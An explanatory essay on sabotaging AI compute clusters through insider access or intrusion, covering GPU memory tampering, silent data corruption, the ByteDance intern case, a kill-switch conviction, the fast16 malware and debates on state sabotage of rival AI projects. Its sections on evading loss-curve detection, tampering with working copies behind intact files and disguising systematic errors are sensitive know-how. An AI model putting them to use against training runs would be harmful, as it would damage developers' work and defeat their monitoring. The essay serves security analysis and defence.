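# Insider threats and cyber intrusions as routes to sabotaging AI compute clusters

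## How a model runs on a cluster and where it can be disturbed

A large AI model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train the model, and later serve it to users, on a cluster of many servers with graphics processors (GPUs) or other AI chips, connected by a fast shared network. Training adjusts the weights step by step over large amounts of data, and inference uses the finished weights to answer requests. During both, the GPUs hold the working copy of the weights in their memory. A person who can run code on those servers may be able to damage that copy without changing the model's stored files or training data.

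No public record describes such an attack on the training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The evidence comes from incidents on other systems and laboratory experiments, each of which covers only part of such an attack. Judging this evidence requires some knowledge of how a job reaches a GPU and who is permitted to do what at each step.

### Sabotage, theft and planted behaviour

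Security engineers commonly divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI. Confidentiality means that weights, training data and users' inputs and outputs stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure for training and inference. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Stealing a copy of the weights breaches confidentiality but does not affect how well the original model works.

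One scheme divides breaches of integrity into model sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, and model subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker, such as writing insecure code in response to a trigger phrase. Halting or slowing a training run is also sabotage in the ordinary sense, but it harms availability rather than integrity. Sabotage is easier than theft or subversion because the attacker doesn't have to move a huge file out of the network unnoticed or train a specific behaviour into the model.

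Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger. They rank direct changes to the weights lower because developers save snapshots throughout training and log the loss (the measure of the model's error) at each one, so a sudden deterioration stands out. They call attacks that slow AI development through bugs in the training infrastructure "quite plausible" but leave them out of scope. Their argument about detection is sound for crude damage, but whether it holds for subtler damage depends on what happens inside a running job.

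### From login to GPU memory

A job is one run of a program on the cluster, and it starts with a user account. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a small cluster at two Austrian sites. Researchers log in through their home institutions, and a central identity service gives each of them an ordinary account on the servers. The user then submits a job to the scheduler, a program that queues requests and assigns each to servers with free GPUs. Jobs at a large company can run in much the same way. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters of 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs that ran on Slurm, the scheduler that the Austrian cluster also uses. Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to the larger one,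 and the jobs ran directly on physical servers with eight GPUs each, without virtual machines.

On the server, the job often runs inside a container, a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs and separates it from other jobs and from the host (the server itself, with its processor, main memory and operating system). A container is a weaker barrier than a separate machine because all containers on a host share the core of one operating system. Its protection also depends on the rights it runs with. The Austrian team chose a container tool that runs entirely with the rights of the user who calls it. They rejected Docker, the best-known alternative, for users' jobs because its background service runs as root, the account that can do anything on the server, and anyone with access to that service effectively has the same power. They still use Docker to start their model servers,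 under one trusted service account. Containers are optional for jobs started from the command line. If the user doesn't specify one, the job runs directly on the host, which Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues consider acceptable on a "semi-trusted" research cluster.

The program can use a GPU only through its driver, the part of the operating system that controls that device. The driver allocates GPU memory, keeps each program's memory separate and starts the calculations. For speed, GPUs also read and write the host's main memory directly. A hardware component called the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) can restrict them to the parts of that memory that the operating system has opened to them. This protects the host from a misbehaving device but does not protect data in the GPU's own memory.

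Finally, the program reads the weights from storage into GPU memory and begins to calculate. On the Austrian cluster, loading 140 gigabytes over the network takes about five seconds. An inference job then returns answers until somebody stops it, while a training job periodically writes its results to storage.

### The file and the working copy

Once a model is loaded, its weights exist both as a file on disk and as a working copy in GPU memory, and changing one does not affect the other. Operators often protect the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. A correct checksum shows that the file is intact, but it does not cover the working copy. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) assumes an attacker who has no influence on training and alters the weights in memory after the operator has loaded the finished model. The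 GPUHammer experiments have flipped bits in the memory of a real GPU, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

Memory hardware offers one partial check, error-correcting code (ECC). It stores extra bits beside the data, which usually let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a unit of memory, or report two without repairing them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists the errors that escape ECC: three or more wrong bits, errors on unprotected communication paths, and errors that arise in the calculation itself. ECC also misses deliberate changes by a program that has permission to write to the working copy, because the hardware encodes whatever the program writes as correct data.

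A served model also depends on data that is held in GPU memory and was never stored in a file. When many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, the serving software can calculate the model's intermediate results for that text once and keep them in memory for every later request. The serving program vLLM keeps a single copy of these results and does not check it. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to change one bit in such a copy and then scored the answers of a model with eight billion weights. Of the correct answers that changed, about 2 per cent became wrong on programming problems and 59 per cent on trivia questions. But trivia answers seldom changed, so changing the bit made only about 3 correct answers in 1,000 wrong, against 38 in 1,000 on a multiple-choice test. Because the wrong answers looked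 like ordinary mistakes, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached data instead of watching the output. They measured only the consequences of a changed bit and assumed that an attacker could change it. The maintainers of vLLM called the threat implausible in current deployments.

### Damage in inference and damage in training

The weights do not change during inference, so an operator can repair a damaged working copy by loading the file again. *Asking Forever* (2026), which includes a bit-flip attack on served models, says the corruption lasts until the model is reloaded. The Austrian cluster unloads its less popular models when they are idle and loads a fresh copy at the next request, but its always-on models stay in GPU memory between requests, so damage to one of those may last longer. Because the weights are fixed, operators can also check them directly. Banerjee and Aarne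 recommend periodically comparing served models with a reference hash, a checksum that is very hard to forge.

A model in training has no fixed correct version to check against, because every step changes the weights. In each step the GPUs process a batch of data, work out how each weight should move to reduce the error, combine these corrections across the whole job and apply them. The next step starts from the result, so one bad server among thousands can affect the entire run. Wang (2026) points out in *SCOUT*, a study of hardware failures in training, that a wrong contribution from one GPU reaches all the others when they combine their corrections, and that the source of the error can no longer be identified from the combined value.

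The error can also persist after the job ends. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state from which the run can resume after a failure. If the state is already corrupt when it is saved, the checkpoint will have the wrong contents but a correct checksum. Restarting from the newest checkpoint may bring the damage back, as Wang notes, and restarting from a much older one discards good work.

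Research on faulty chips gives some idea of how often an error lasts. Such chips sometimes return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitated this in two small language models, of 124 and 135 million weights, by corrupting calculations in 1 per cent of the training steps. Some errors made the loss jump, but their effects faded as clean steps followed. Others hardly moved the loss at the time but left the largest differences at the end. Altenbernd and colleagues placed faults in one type of calculation after another while training a model of 60 million weights on a single GPU. In every run the weights drifted from those of an undisturbed run, but in most the loss stayed close to normal.

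These results weaken the expectation that tampering will show in the loss curve, but less than they may seem to. Xia and colleagues judged whether an error had a lasting effect by comparing the final loss with the largest gap between undisturbed runs. That gap was below 0.0005 for both models, so an effect could count as lasting and still be tiny. When they injected errors densely, unprotected training diverged, which an operator would be unlikely to miss. Both teams also used random or systematic faults on models far below frontier size. Neither experiment addresses how much an attacker could gain by choosing errors for their effect.

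### The layers and their permissions

Foreign code, meaning code that a job's owner did not intend to run, can act on the working copy from inside the job, from another job on the same GPU, from the host's operating system or driver, or from firmware. The permissions it needs vary greatly by location.

Code running inside a training job faces hardly any barrier to tampering with the model. It is meant to change the weights, and the driver, ECC and the container do not stop it from doing so. An attacker needs only permission to alter a script, software library, container image or checkpoint that the job loads. Colleagues on the same project may well have that permission already. An attacker may not even need an account on the cluster. In *Becoming the trainer*, an account of simulated attacks by IBM's security testers, Hawkins observes that training systems commonly fetch new code from a shared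 repository and run it automatically, so write access to the repository can be enough.

Another job can run on the same GPU only if an administrator has allowed sharing. A job that requests a GPU typically gets the whole one, according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*. The administrator may instead turn on time-slicing, in which several users' programs take turns on one GPU without memory or fault isolation between them. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* lists the cluster administrator's role among the prerequisites for enabling time-slicing on its platform. Once it is enabled, a user needs only an ordinary account to run a job on a shared GPU. NVIDIA's alternative, Multi-Instance GPU, divides the chip into partitions that the hardware keeps apart.

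A neighbour with ordinary rights still cannot write to another job's weights, because the driver gives each program its own range of addresses. To do so, it would have to exploit a flaw in the driver or a physical weakness in the memory chips. Yamamoto and Matsuura name three conditions for the physical attack: the GPU uses GDDR6, a type of graphics memory in which researchers have produced bit flips; strangers share the GPU without hardware partitions; and the flips go undetected, which is likelier where a cloud provider leaves ECC off. All three can hold on certain workstation GPUs that clouds rent out, but they are unlikely to all hold for a large training run. A run that keeps thousands of GPUs busy has no reason to share them, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends time-slicing for work that uses a GPU lightly, such as inference services that idle between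 requests.

Running code in the host's operating system or driver normally requires root or an equivalent, such as access to Docker's background service. On an ordinary server, someone with root can read and change the memory of every job, replace the driver and reconfigure the IOMMU, and containers offer no protection against this. Few people should have this permission. Anyone else can get it only through a software flaw, such as one that lets a program break out of its container. Root on one host does not give root on others, but one host may be enough to disturb a training run because of how the GPUs combine their results.

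Firmware is the software inside a device such as a GPU, a network card or the server's main board, and it starts before the operating system. Replacing it usually requires root access to the host, access to the controller that administrators use to manage the server remotely, or physical access. Manufacturers also commonly design devices to accept only digitally signed firmware. An attacker who manages to replace the firmware gains persistence, because firmware survives a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

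### What insiders and intruders start with

An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee, intern, contractor or administrator. Banerjee and Aarne write that insiders also know the internal systems and the gaps in monitoring, and that junior researchers and engineers often have hands-on access to training pipelines and weights but are less visible than executives. Insiders may act out of personal grievance or ideology, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. An intruder is an outsider who starts without this access or knowledge and has to get in through stolen credentials, a software flaw or a service left exposed to the internet.

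An intruder who logs in with a stolen account has the same permissions as its owner. All of the attacks that Hawkins describes rely on valid credentials, and for several of them Hawkins gives the minimum rights the account needs. Read-only access is enough to copy a model, while replacing a stored model requires write access to the storage. One route to running code on the machines where researchers develop their models requires administrative rights over the training service. A researcher's ordinary account does not have root access, so logging in with a stolen one does not give an intruder root access either.

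Intruders can move from their first account to one with more access, because notebooks and training servers often store passwords for other systems in plain text. An employee could find the same passwords. Insiders often know which job matters and what its loss curve normally looks like, whereas an intruder has to find this out while connected, which risks discovery. But insiders act under their own names and within reach of the local police. Limits on what an account can do work against both groups, but vetting staff works only against insiders.

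## The ByteDance intern accused of disrupting training jobs, 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of interfering with his own team's model training. He has since admitted stopping another intern's program several times, and a Beijing court has ordered him to pay damages for breach of contract. The wider allegation, that he altered code to disrupt training jobs for weeks, remains unproven. ByteDance's appeal against the ruling was still pending in mid-October 2026.

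### ByteDance's account and the lawsuit

The intern, by then a graduate student at Peking University, had worked since 2021 in the team that develops technology for ByteDance's commercial business. ByteDance says the interference took place in June and July 2024. It dismissed him in August and at first left further discipline to his university. The case became public in mid-October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media, and ByteDance published a statement on 19 October. According to a translation published by the news site Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It denied any effect on commercial projects, online services or its large models.

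On 5 November ByteDance sent its staff a disciplinary notice. According to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, the company told them that the intern had written and modified code to attack the training jobs because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources. Later that month the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted ByteDance's suit for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh of Reuters called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for so large a sum.

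### The rumour of 8,000 GPUs

Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, recounts social media posts claiming that a trainee had planted malicious code on a GPU cluster, caused up to $10 million in damage and then sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". Other posts put the number of GPUs at more than 8,000. ByteDance called both figures seriously exaggerated. The article's headline nevertheless gives the $10 million as fact.

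Translation has added to the confusion. The Chinese phrase for the rumoured loss means roughly ten million dollars or more. Mo and Goh wrote of "millions", while Chen wrote of "tens of millions" in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

ByteDance sued for about $1 million, which is the closest thing to an official estimate of the damage. Legal experts cited by TechNode considered the sum consistent with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage in October, when its reputation was at stake, but little reason to do so in court a month later. The claim is therefore evidence against the higher figures, although a company may well sue only for losses it can document.

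### Denial, partial admission and ruling

In 2024 the public learned of the intern's response to the accusation only secondhand. Unnamed ByteDance insiders told the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* that he had repeatedly denied interfering with the training jobs and blamed another intern, and that the company sued him partly for this reason.

He gave his own version on a podcast in October 2026, days after news that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet (Zimubang in Latin script), compares what he said there with earlier accounts. He admitted stopping or freezing another intern's program about five times in about ten days, with software he had asked GPT, OpenAI's language model, to write. He said the other intern had been taking over colleagues' GPUs and shutting down their programs, and that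 the team's manager had not intervened. He called his own conduct wrong but denied that it had harmed anyone else's research or that he had been short of GPUs himself.

He also denied ever blaming someone else and said he had apologised to his colleagues in an internal meeting at the end of July 2024. His account contradicts what the insiders said in 2024, and no public document shows which is correct.

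By then the court had awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected both its claim for 8 million yuan in tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract) and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) summarizes an article by Bloomberg reporters, who have read a copy of the ruling. According to that summary, the intern must pay the 500,000 yuan and also forfeits all his wages. The intern says that the 500,000 yuan equals three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

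The court has not published its reasons. It may have doubted the damage, the amount or the legal basis of the larger claim. The ruling does not confirm the longer campaign that ByteDance alleges, because the few interruptions that the intern admits could also amount to a breach of contract.

### The former colleagues' version

Soon after the podcast, former colleagues circulated a much more serious account. Five people signed it, according to 字母榜. They include two joint first authors on Goku, a ByteDance video generation project, and the first author on LlamaGen, a smaller image generation project. 凤凰网科技 looked up three of the names on the code-sharing site GitHub and found ByteDance internships among them, as well as two first authors on Goku. This supports their claim to have worked at ByteDance but doesn't verify their allegations.

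The colleagues say the interference lasted from March to the end of July 2024, well over twice as long as ByteDance says. They say it began with LlamaGen, which used no more than 100 GPUs, and turned to Goku between May and July. They accuse the intern of altering files that the training jobs loaded, including a stored set of weights and installed copies of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. They say some of these changes affected how jobs read their data or updated the weights. They also accuse him of killing parts of jobs that ran across several servers. According to the colleagues, the interference looked like random faults in the software or the machines.

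At first, Goku's training stopped every day or two. Later it seldom ran stably for two or three hours, and eventually the loss jumped so often that the team could no longer run meaningful experiments. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the jobs around the clock. Because the errors were intermittent, a good run after a repair did not show that the repair had worked.

On 30 July, by the same account, a team member found altered PyTorch code in a container on one machine. The login records showed only two users, the machine's owner and the intern. The intern said he had wanted to study the code, and the team let the matter rest that day because it had no further evidence. The next day another colleague found many files in the intern's personal folder that looked designed to disrupt training, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

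No court has made findings on these allegations. The colleagues write as injured parties and want to warn investors, while the intern has a new company to protect. Their account also fits poorly with ByteDance's assurance that its large models were unaffected, since they say the company gave Goku priority for GPUs and brought in engineers from Seed, its main AI research group, to work on it. ByteDance may have meant only its language models. Named witnesses now support the 2024 rumour that the intern attended the meetings where colleagues looked for the cause, but none has backed the figure of 8,000 GPUs.

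### Access and grievance

None of these versions requires rare skill or lengthy privilege escalation from an outside account. The intern already worked on the team's machines, and he says a chatbot wrote the program he used. He says the other intern had administrator rights, which suggests that the team gave such rights to at least some of its interns. The former colleagues allege that his scripts also used administrator rights, to replace the installed copies of PyTorch. If so, a project member's normal access included control over software that other people's jobs depended on, which is more access than someone needs just to train a model. Code review would probably not have caught such a change, because it went directly onto the machines instead of through a shared repository.

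The intern's place in the team may have mattered as much as his permissions. His colleagues say he was in the chat group where they discussed the failures, heard every day which causes they suspected, and adjusted his code accordingly. They had opened these discussions to everyone involved because they trusted one another.

Every account of the motive involves a quarrel over GPUs. ByteDance cites dissatisfaction with the team's allocation, and the intern cites anger at a colleague who took more than his share. The former colleagues point to the intern's own project, an image generator called VAR. It had about as many GPUs as Goku when Goku started in April, but in June ByteDance began to favour Goku. That timing fits the interference with Goku better than the earlier interference with LlamaGen, a small project that, the colleagues write, did not yet involve any large-scale competition for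 computing power. Researchers who share a cluster often disagree about GPUs, and hardly any are known to have sabotaged a colleague's work, so such a grievance does little to predict who will.

### Altered files, not altered memory

Even the most serious version of the allegations describes an attack through programs and stored files. Nobody alleges that the intern flipped bits in GPU memory or tampered with a driver or firmware. Altered training code does change the copy of the model in memory, but it does so by running as part of the training job. The case therefore gives no evidence that someone can damage a model in memory while leaving its files and code intact.

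The tampered files also left evidence on disk, which an attack on memory might not have done. When LlamaGen's training went wrong in the spring, its developers downloaded a fresh copy of the weights they suspected, and the problem disappeared, although they did not find out why. Comparing checksums of the old file and the published one would have shown them that the two differed. The altered PyTorch code also stayed on disk, where somebody eventually read it.

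If the colleagues are right, the case is still a real example of an attack through infrastructure bugs, which Banerjee and Aarne considered quite plausible. It also qualifies their point that a sudden deterioration stands out in the logs. The Goku team saw the loss jump for weeks but took the jumps for technical faults until somebody found the code.

### A conviction for comparison

In the United States, a software developer named Davis Lu stood trial for sabotaging his employer's systems. He worked for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. Prosecutors do not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing the local news site Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a maker of power-management equipment. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu began the sabotage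 after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and prevented logins. He had also written a "kill switch" to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and it affected thousands of users worldwide. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

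Like the ByteDance intern, Lu had legitimate access and a grievance about his position at work, and the damage came from code. But he attacked ordinary business servers, so his conviction does not show how well such an attack would work against AI training. It does establish, to the standard of a criminal trial, that an aggrieved developer can do serious damage even after his employer has cut back his access. Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer’s Systems* (2025) reports that Eaton's investigators put the loss at more than $360,000, and the company needed more than a year to remove his code. The case also shows that disabling a suspected insider's account, the usual first response, can be dangerous, because Lu had set his kill switch to trigger when his account was disabled.

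## fast16: malware that falsified calculations in memory

fast16 is a piece of malware from 2005 that made engineering software give wrong results. It changed the software while the computer was loading it into memory and left the program file on disk as it was. SentinelLABS, the research unit of the security company SentinelOne, published the first analysis in April 2026 and updated it in May. In the ByteDance case, by the former colleagues' account, somebody eventually found the altered code on a disk. Comparing program files would not have exposed fast16, because the stored copy of the program was still the manufacturer's. The malware ran on Windows PCs and had nothing to do with AI, but it is probably the closest public precedent for corrupting a long calculation behind intact files.

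### How it changed a program

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes two main components of the malware. One, built on 30 August 2005, posed as an ordinary Windows service, installed the malware and copied it to other machines. The other, a driver called fast16.sys built six weeks earlier, ran as part of the operating system, between the disk and everything that read from it. When Windows fetched one of the targeted programs, the driver replaced some of its instructions on their way into memory, so the user ran a modified version.

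The driver recognised its targets with 101 rules, each of which paired a pattern of machine instructions with an action to take when the pattern appeared. Most of the changes only redirected the program, but one inserted a long block of arithmetic that scaled the numbers in three of the program's internal tables. SentinelOne concluded from this block that the malware was meant to falsify results, not to steal data or gain access.

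Installing a driver requires administrator rights, which fast16 got on each new machine through weak or default administrator passwords. It did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products. SentinelOne does not explain how the first copy entered the network, so either an insider or an intruder may have brought it in. The engineering program's file was clean, but the driver had its own file, which anyone checking the list of installed drivers could have found.

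### Errors that repeat

A crash or an absurd result makes an engineer suspect the computer, but a plausible result that is wrong in the same direction every time does not. Random errors can be noticed because repeated runs disagree, and averaging removes most of the error. If each of a hundred runs is off by about 5 per cent at random, their average will typically be off by only 0.5 per cent. If every run is 5 per cent too low, the average is also 5 per cent too low, and the agreement between runs makes the figure look reliable, so the engineer looks for the fault in the design.

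SentinelOne writes that repeating the calculation on a second, clean computer would have foiled the sabotage. But fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network, so a second computer there would probably have given the same wrong answer. A useful check needs a machine on a different network, with different administrators.

A trial calculation with a known answer might not have revealed the tampering either. *Fast16*, an analysis published by the security company Symantec in May 2026, reports that the malware altered only simulations of high explosives compressing a very dense material. A test simulating a car crash, the everyday use of such software, would have given the correct result even on an infected machine.

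Even in the targeted simulations, the malware delayed the error. In one of the three mechanisms that Symantec describes, it waited until the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. It then reduced the calculated pressure by a percentage that grew linearly with density and would have left 1 per cent of the true value at a density of 60. The pressure was about 3 per cent too low at a density of 31 and about 10 per cent too low at 33. The curve on the engineer's screen therefore bent gradually, whereas a sudden drop would have looked like a fault.

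### Which programs it targeted

SentinelOne had the malware but not the programs it was meant to alter, so its researchers turned the driver's rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and they were tools for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics. The best matches came from LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes, impacts and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese package for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese system for modelling water.

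A match shows that a program contains similar instructions, but not that the attackers meant to target it. PKPM is further in doubt because every PKPM file for which SentinelOne gives a build date was built after the malware, the earliest by three months. Earlier versions may have contained the same code, but the attackers could not have worked from these files. The LS-DYNA and MOHID files are older, dating from 2003 and 2002 respectively.

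Within days of the first report, an independent analyst examined the block of arithmetic. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* describes code that waits until a simulation reaches a set point, then calculates an artificial response and substitutes it for the real one. The analyst thought LS-DYNA was the likely target but had no solid evidence, and could not tell what physical quantity the numbers in the malware's settings represented. Two of those numbers, 60 and 48, appear as densities in Symantec's later analysis, which gives Symantec's reading some independent support.

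Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program. It did not confirm PKPM or MOHID, although it allows that some of the patterns may belong to other simulation software. Symantec argues that uranium is the only material studied with these programs that fits, and that it reaches the densities in question only when the explosives of a nuclear weapon compress it. SentinelOne's report had described fast16 in general terms, as sabotage of high-precision calculation. Within a month, Symantec had specified that it interfered with the design of nuclear weapons.

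The driver's rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Symantec noticed that the attackers added support for an older build after a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the newer build for their strange results and gone back to the older one, leading the attackers to add support for it. If so, somebody was telling the attackers which build the engineers used.

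### Victims, effect and authors

Nobody has publicly identified a victim. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, believes the target was Iran. Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* says that nuclear experts are certain of this, but in it Albright himself says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The institute's analysis, reprinted in part in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, likewise calls Iran only a "credible target". The case for Iran rests on circumstantial evidence, namely the period, the focus on uranium and the known use of both programs there.

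No government has been shown to be responsible for fast16. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including a list of drivers that helped NSA operators recognise and avoid other governments' malware. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on", which suggests that the NSA knew the malware and regarded it as friendly. Zero Day describes the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely author. *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, calls it "probably US in origin" but adds no evidence.

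The malware's effect on the engineers is the least certain part of the case. Zero Day, citing interviews with Symantec's researchers, reports that the false figures would have persuaded engineers that a working design had failed. They would have changed their calculations or added explosive, then got another disappointing result. Albright expects that this wasted time and lowered morale, but doubts that any wrong figure ended up in a real device. Symantec's written analysis is less definite. When its researchers ran a tampered simulation, the uranium appeared more compressed than it should have been, which could make a design look better rather than worse. The analysis leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or just anomalies.

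It is also unclear how well the deception worked. Albright thinks engineers would not have noticed pressures that were 1 to 5 per cent too low, but the mechanism described above exceeds 5 per cent soon after it starts. Symantec points out that the malware changed individual output values, which made them inconsistent with the others, and that an expert might have noticed. The switching between versions may mean that the engineers did notice the inconsistency but drew the wrong conclusion. They would have had little reason to suspect sabotage in 2005, five years before Stuxnet was discovered.

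Analysts also disagree about whether fast16 came well before Stuxnet. SentinelOne says it came at least five years earlier. Zero Day objects that Stuxnet was already in development in 2005 and reached Iranian machines in 2007, which makes the two roughly contemporary. The malware escaped notice for a long time. Somebody uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in 2017, but when SentinelOne checked years later, only one of the service's scanners flagged it, with limited confidence.

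### How far the comparison with AI training holds

A large training run resembles the calculations that fast16 attacked, though less closely than it first appears. It is long and expensive, consists almost entirely of arithmetic, and runs on similarly configured servers, so malware that works on one will probably work on the next. SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of attacks on very expensive computing of national importance. It names physics, cryptography and nuclear research as examples but does not mention AI.

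Training tolerates a good deal of numerical noise. The corrections to the weights already vary from batch to batch, and some of the errors that Xia and colleagues injected faded on their own. Some systematic errors would also do little harm. Many large models are trained with Adam, which divides the correction to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent corrections. If malware cut every correction to a tenth of its proper size, this division would cancel nearly all of the change. The crude scaling that ruins a physics simulation may therefore leave a training run almost unharmed.

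But those errors faded because clean steps followed, and malware like fast16 could disturb every step in the same way. An attacker who understood the training method could also avoid errors that it cancels. Whoever wrote fast16 plainly had that kind of knowledge about explosives and matched the error to the calculation with great care, but this doesn't establish how much the same care would achieve against a language model.

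A second difference is how often the software changes. fast16 looked for exact sequences of instructions, and a new version of the target program could break the match, which is why the attackers needed nine or ten sets of rules. AI developers may change their training code daily and often recompile parts of it for each job, so an outsider would struggle to keep up by matching instructions. Lower-level software, such as drivers and widely used libraries, changes less often, and attackers who followed one group of engineers through up to ten builds could presumably keep up with it. An insider who can edit the training code would not need to match instructions, although a colleague might read the change.

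The most important difference is that AI developers can test the product itself. They can copy the finished weights to clean servers and measure how well the model writes programs or answers questions. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage that lowers a model's abilities relatively easy to detect. If Albright is right that by 2005 Iran had cut its weapons work back to computer simulation, without physical tests, its engineers had nothing to compare the computer's answers with.

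But a poor score shows only that a model is weak, not why. Developers also have to know how good the model should have been, which they can only estimate from earlier models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that training runs vary and are hard to predict even without bugs, and that this gives attackers cover. It doesn't measure how large a loss the variation could hide. A small loss could probably go unnoticed, but it would gain the attacker little. A large one would set off an investigation, which might still blame the data, the design or the hardware, as the Goku team did for weeks by its members' account. By the time a finished model disappoints, the computing time has already been used. Testing protects users from a damaged model better than it protects the developer from delay, and fast16's creators seem to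 have wanted delay.

fast16 altered programs that ran on a PC's main processor, not on GPUs, under versions of Windows that nobody would use for AI training. Its driver does not work on Windows 7 or later, and Symantec does not know whether a modern version exists. A driver on the host could in principle alter the code sent to GPUs, but fast16 does not demonstrate this. It also did not alter stored numbers directly, as an attack that flips bits in a model's weights would.

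### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

Developing fast16 took money, nuclear expertise and years of patience. That points to a state, whose reasons for sabotage differ from an aggrieved employee's. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states would rather disable a rival's superintelligence project than wait for its outcome. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The paper argues that a state that built it and kept control could dominate all others, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone.

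If every government knows this, none can expect to finish such a project undisturbed. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could still strike back. They describe a series of escalating measures that starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, in which recruited or blackmailed insiders tamper with weights or data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model is mediocre. The later stages are open cyberattacks on cooling and power, and then physical attacks on data centres. The paper cites Stuxnet as a precedent for the covert stage. A closer precedent is fast16, which had not been publicly analysed when the paper was written, because it corrupted calculations without breaking machines.

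Policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney dispute that such a standoff would hold. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps. A government would have to decide which step is one too many, and it may not be able to see how far its rival has come. Acting early risks a conflict over a project that may come to nothing, but by the time the government is certain, it may be too late to act.

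They also doubt that the attacks would succeed. A cyberattack alone may not stop a developer, which can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A government that is unsure of success and afraid of the response cannot make a convincing threat. It may prefer to steal the model, which would keep it in the race without stopping its rival.

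A commenter defending the paper replied that at least one line is clear enough. If a developer set thousands of AI systems to do AI research without people, the effort would probably take months, during which other states could notice and disrupt it. This answers part of the objection about timing, provided the project is as large and visible as the commenter assumes. It is a weaker answer for covert sabotage, because an attacker has to be inside the network and understand the training software before the run it wants to spoil.

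fast16 helps each side of this dispute on a different point. It supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a state will corrupt a rival's calculations if it fears the result enough. It also shows how poorly such an operation suits deterrence. A threat works only if the rival knows about it, and fast16 depended on the victims' not knowing. A government could announce that it is willing to sabotage AI projects without revealing any particular operation, but its rival would then inspect its clusters much more closely than engineers inspected their PCs in 2005.

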